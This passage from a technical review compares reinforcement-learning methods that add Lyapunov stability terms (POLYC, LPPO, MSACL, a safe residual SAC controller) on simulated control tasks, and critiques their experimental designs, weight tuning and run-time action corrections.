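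Zhang and colleagues later tested both algorithms on six tasks. They trained each algorithm five times, kept the best policy and ran it from 100 fixed starting states. The reward penalises distance from the target and control effort, and adds a bonus for staying very close to the target. The table gives the average reward per step and the share of runs that came within 0.01 of the target.

| Task | PPO reward | POLYC reward | PPO reached target | POLYC reached target |
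|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 27.1 | 32.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum (harder version) | −6,443 | −2,577 | 0% | 69% |
| Ducted fan | −8.5 | 82.3 | 94% | 100% |
| Two-link arm | −677 | −172 | 48% | 60% |
| Car tracking | 10.2 | 40.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Quadrotor tracking | −12,837 | −17,528 | 0% | 0% |

POLYC earned more reward than PPO on five of the six tasks. The average rewards exaggerate some of the differences, because a few failed runs can dominate an average. If PPO's successful runs with the ducted fan scored about 82, as POLYC's did, then six failures averaging about −1,430 would account for the whole gap. The pendulum result is the most striking, because PPO never reached the target.

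POLYC's successful runs took fewer steps than PPO's to reach the target on the oscillator (66 against 111) and the car (82 against 103), but more on the ducted fan (131 against 113).

Choosing the best of five policies also hides how often training fails, and a stability term might reduce those failures. POLYC's failure on the quadrotor conflicts with both earlier papers, in which it learned to follow a path. The three teams used different quadrotor models and code, so a stability term's success on one quadrotor is weak evidence that it will work on another.

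### Why a stability term can raise return

A constraint can't raise the best possible return, so POLYC and LPPO can get a higher return than PPO only by learning more from their training. They probably do this because a change in $L$ is an earlier and less noisy signal than PPO's advantage, which adds up prediction errors over many later steps.

Suppose one action moves a robot towards its goal and has a true advantage of 0.1, while another moves it away and has a true advantage of −0.1. Each advantage estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. PPO needs about 200 samples of each action before the difference between their averages is twice its standard error. If $L$ rises after the second action and LPPO subtracts 0.4 from that action's advantage, the difference grows from 0.2 to 0.6, and LPPO needs only about 22 samples of each action.

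The same penalty does harm if the reward favours moving away from the goal. If the two advantages are swapped, the penalty makes the action towards the goal look better by 0.2 when it is worse by 0.2. After 200 samples, the evidence for the wrong action under LPPO would be as strong as the evidence for the right one under PPO.

This example assumes that $L$ already indicates the way to the goal. In practice, $L$ starts out random and is trained on the current policy's runs, so a policy that never gets near the goal provides little useful training data. That may be why POLYC didn't help on Zhang and colleagues' quadrotor. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that their methods can succeed only if the underlying algorithm does.

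MSACL, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on SAC, did learn to fly this quadrotor. They varied $n$, the number of steps over which it checks the decrease in $L$. It reached the target in every run with $n = 20$ and in none with $n = 1$. The stability term in their formula sums over steps 1 to $n-1$, so it vanishes at $n = 1$, which makes the comparison close to a test with and without the term. But a larger $n$ also puts more recorded steps into each training batch, which could explain part of the improvement.

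### The unstable reactor

Reward and stability also have the same target in the reactor task that Torraca Neto and colleagues simulated, because $L$ is the negative of the learned value function. They trained PPO, SAC, DDPG and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) with and without the Lyapunov penalties, and benchmarked them against a controller that used the reactor's exact equations.

Halfway through each run, the target temperature changed. Without the penalties, PPO and SAC overshot the new target and oscillated, and PPO deviated the most. With the penalties, overshoot and variability fell for all four algorithms, and PPO's cooling adjustments became much smoother. According to the abstract, all four also earned more reward, but the discussion of the reward plot mentions only PPO, SAC and DDPG. The paper gives no figures for the gains.

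The 20 test runs for each policy differed mainly in measurement noise, which rose from 0 to 0.5%. They measure how well one trained policy performs under noise, but not how much results vary between training runs. An automatic search chose the settings for every algorithm, and the constrained versions had two extra weights to tune. For SAC, the search also tuned the random seed. Some of the constrained versions' improvement could therefore come from tuning.

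A change of target also causes a small conflict between the penalty and accurate value estimates. The reactor is suddenly far from its target, so the value function has to drop to stay accurate, but the penalty discourages this drop. This is probably why the value estimates of the constrained PPO and SAC showed larger spikes at these moments. Torraca Neto and colleagues suggest switching off the penalties during a change of target.

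### When reward and stability conflict

In Chang and Gao's walking tasks, Walker and Hopper, robots are rewarded for speed, and $L$ concerns only posture. They report that, over five seeds, POLYC typically learned faster than PPO and about as fast as SAC. All three earned high rewards, and POLYC's robots had better posture and gaits.

The result shows that the stability term can help even when the reward has no explicit term for stability. However, reward and stability conflict little in these tasks, because in the standard versions a run ends when the robot falls, so staying upright also helps it collect reward. A harder test would reward HalfCheetah for speed while training $L$ to bring it to rest, then increase $\beta$ to measure how much return it loses.

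Stability constraints have reduced performance on tasks where they conflict more strongly with the reward. Perkins and Barto's pendulum swung up 6 to 8% more slowly when every action had to add energy, and Kushwaha and Biron found that a stability constraint lowered SAC's return when a quadrotor followed a moving reference. LPPO's quadrotor also followed a moving reference but gained reward, which may be because PPO left more room for improvement than SAC did. LPPO also used a fixed weight, while the multiplier in *LC-SAC* kept rising because of violations the agent couldn't avoid.

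*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies a conflict between stability and communication. Its agent chooses a control input and how long to hold it before the next update. The agent earns extra reward for waiting, because each update uses sensing, computation and bandwidth. The paper compares the agent with a classical rule that waits as long as a linear model predicts that $L$ will fall fast enough. The learned policies in this table use DQN.

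| System | Classical Lyapunov rule, average wait | Learned policy, average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.20 s | 0.40 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.21 s | 0.31 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.08 s | 0.28 s |

The classical rule's waiting time was between about a third and nearly three quarters shorter than the learned policy's. Haroon and colleagues conclude that longer waits are safe on average even where the model predicts a violation. Some of the difference may come from the rule's linear model and fixed controller, but the experiment gives an idea of how much reward can be lost by requiring the Lyapunov function to decrease at every step when the reward favours something else.

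### Correcting actions at run time

POLYC and LPPO use a Lyapunov term only during training, so nothing stops the robot from breaking the Lyapunov condition afterwards. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) combines a training penalty with a run-time correction. It trains the policy with SAC rather than PPO, and the policy adds a limited torque to the output of a Slotine–Li controller, a classical controller for robot arms that adapts to unknown masses.

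During training, a learned multiplier penalises violations of a required rate of decrease in $L$. The run-time correction replaces each proposed torque with the closest one that meets the requirement, using the same kind of projection as Chow and colleagues' action layer.

To separate the components' effects, Cirrincione and Fagiolini switched parts of the system on and off while keeping the same trained policy for a simulated two-joint arm. The table shows the tracking error in radians with a 0.4 kg payload.

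| Controller | Normal friction | Five times the friction |
|---|---|---|
| Slotine–Li alone | 0.417 | 0.398 |
| With learned torque, no correction | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| With correction from a hand-derived $L$ | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| With correction from the learned $L$ | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| With correction from the learned $L$ and an extra safety margin | 0.443 | 0.452 |

With the learned $L$, the correction reduced the policy's error by 38% under normal friction and 7% under high friction. The safety margin increased the error by more than the correction reduced it.

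The experiment can't isolate the effect of the training penalty, because every row with a learned torque uses the same policy, which was trained with the penalty. That would require a second policy trained without it. Plain SAC diverged within ten episodes, but it also lacked the Slotine–Li controller, so it isn't a fair substitute. The policy was also trained with the correction switched on, so removing the correction afterwards may do more harm than never having had it, and the table may overstate the correction's benefit.

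The 0.4 kg payload is where the method worked best. Across 16 combinations of payload and friction, it beat the Slotine–Li controller in only three. With no payload and normal friction, its error was 22.1 radians, compared with 0.5 for Slotine–Li. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this failure partly to states where torque has almost no effect on $L$, so the projection formula divides by a number close to zero and demands a huge correction. (At 0.2 kg under high friction, their text reports a 32% improvement, but their table shows the error more than doubling.)

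In a second experiment, on a simulated seven-joint arm, the correction changed 36% of actions when training started afresh. When training resumed from an earlier checkpoint, it changed around 70% across nine training variants. Cirrincione and Fagiolini explain that $L$ adapts to whatever policy generates its data and then penalises departures from that policy. POLYC and LPPO also learn $L$ from the current policy's behaviour, so they could make a poor policy harder to improve, although nobody has tested this.

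Haroon and colleagues also use a run-time safeguard, which hands control to a standard linear controller when the predicted state is unsafe. They removed the safeguard and its training penalty together but kept a Lyapunov term in the reward. The average wait between updates fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and the systems strayed further from their targets. Again, the test doesn't show whether the penalty or the safeguard mattered more.

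PPO trained badly with this safeguard. On the pendulum, its best policy waited only about 0.09 seconds between updates on average, compared with 0.40 for DQN. PPO either updated as often as possible or kept triggering the safeguard. Haroon and colleagues suggest that algorithms that store past experience learn better from rare, large penalties, which here were 100 for triggering the safeguard and 1,000 for failure. A safeguard that works well with SAC or DQN may therefore need a different penalty to work with PPO.

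### Choosing the weights and moving to hardware

Gill and Constantiescu tuned the weights $\mu$ and $\beta$ by hand and tested LPPO on one task. They didn't vary the weights systematically, so a user with a different robot can't tell how carefully to choose them or what happens if the choice is wrong.

Chang and Gao tried adjusting $\beta$ during training, as if it were a Lagrange multiplier, and saw little difference in performance. But the update printed in their paper lowers $\beta$ when $L$ rises, when a multiplier should increase. If their code matched the formula, the trial can't show whether a properly learned weight would help.

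Wang and colleagues ran POLYC with the weight $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 on ten tasks, most of which involved reaching a target position or speed. SAC, trained to minimise the same task cost without a Lyapunov condition, did better on nine of them. The fixed weight may have suited some tasks badly. Training also lasted at most a million steps, which favours SAC because it reuses old data. The comparison therefore gives a reason to prefer SAC when data are scarce, but without a plain PPO baseline it doesn't show whether the Lyapunov term helped or hurt PPO.

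All of these experiments ran in simulation, where a program can usually read the robot's state exactly. On a real robot, sensor noise would affect the stability term more than it affects the reward, because the estimated rate of change divides a small difference in $L$ by a short time. If readings are 0.01 seconds apart, an error of 0.001 in one value of $L$ changes the estimated rate by 0.1, which equals the required rate of decrease when $\mu = 0.1$. Comparing states ten steps apart would make the error ten times smaller, but would make it harder to tell which of the ten actions caused a rise in $L$.
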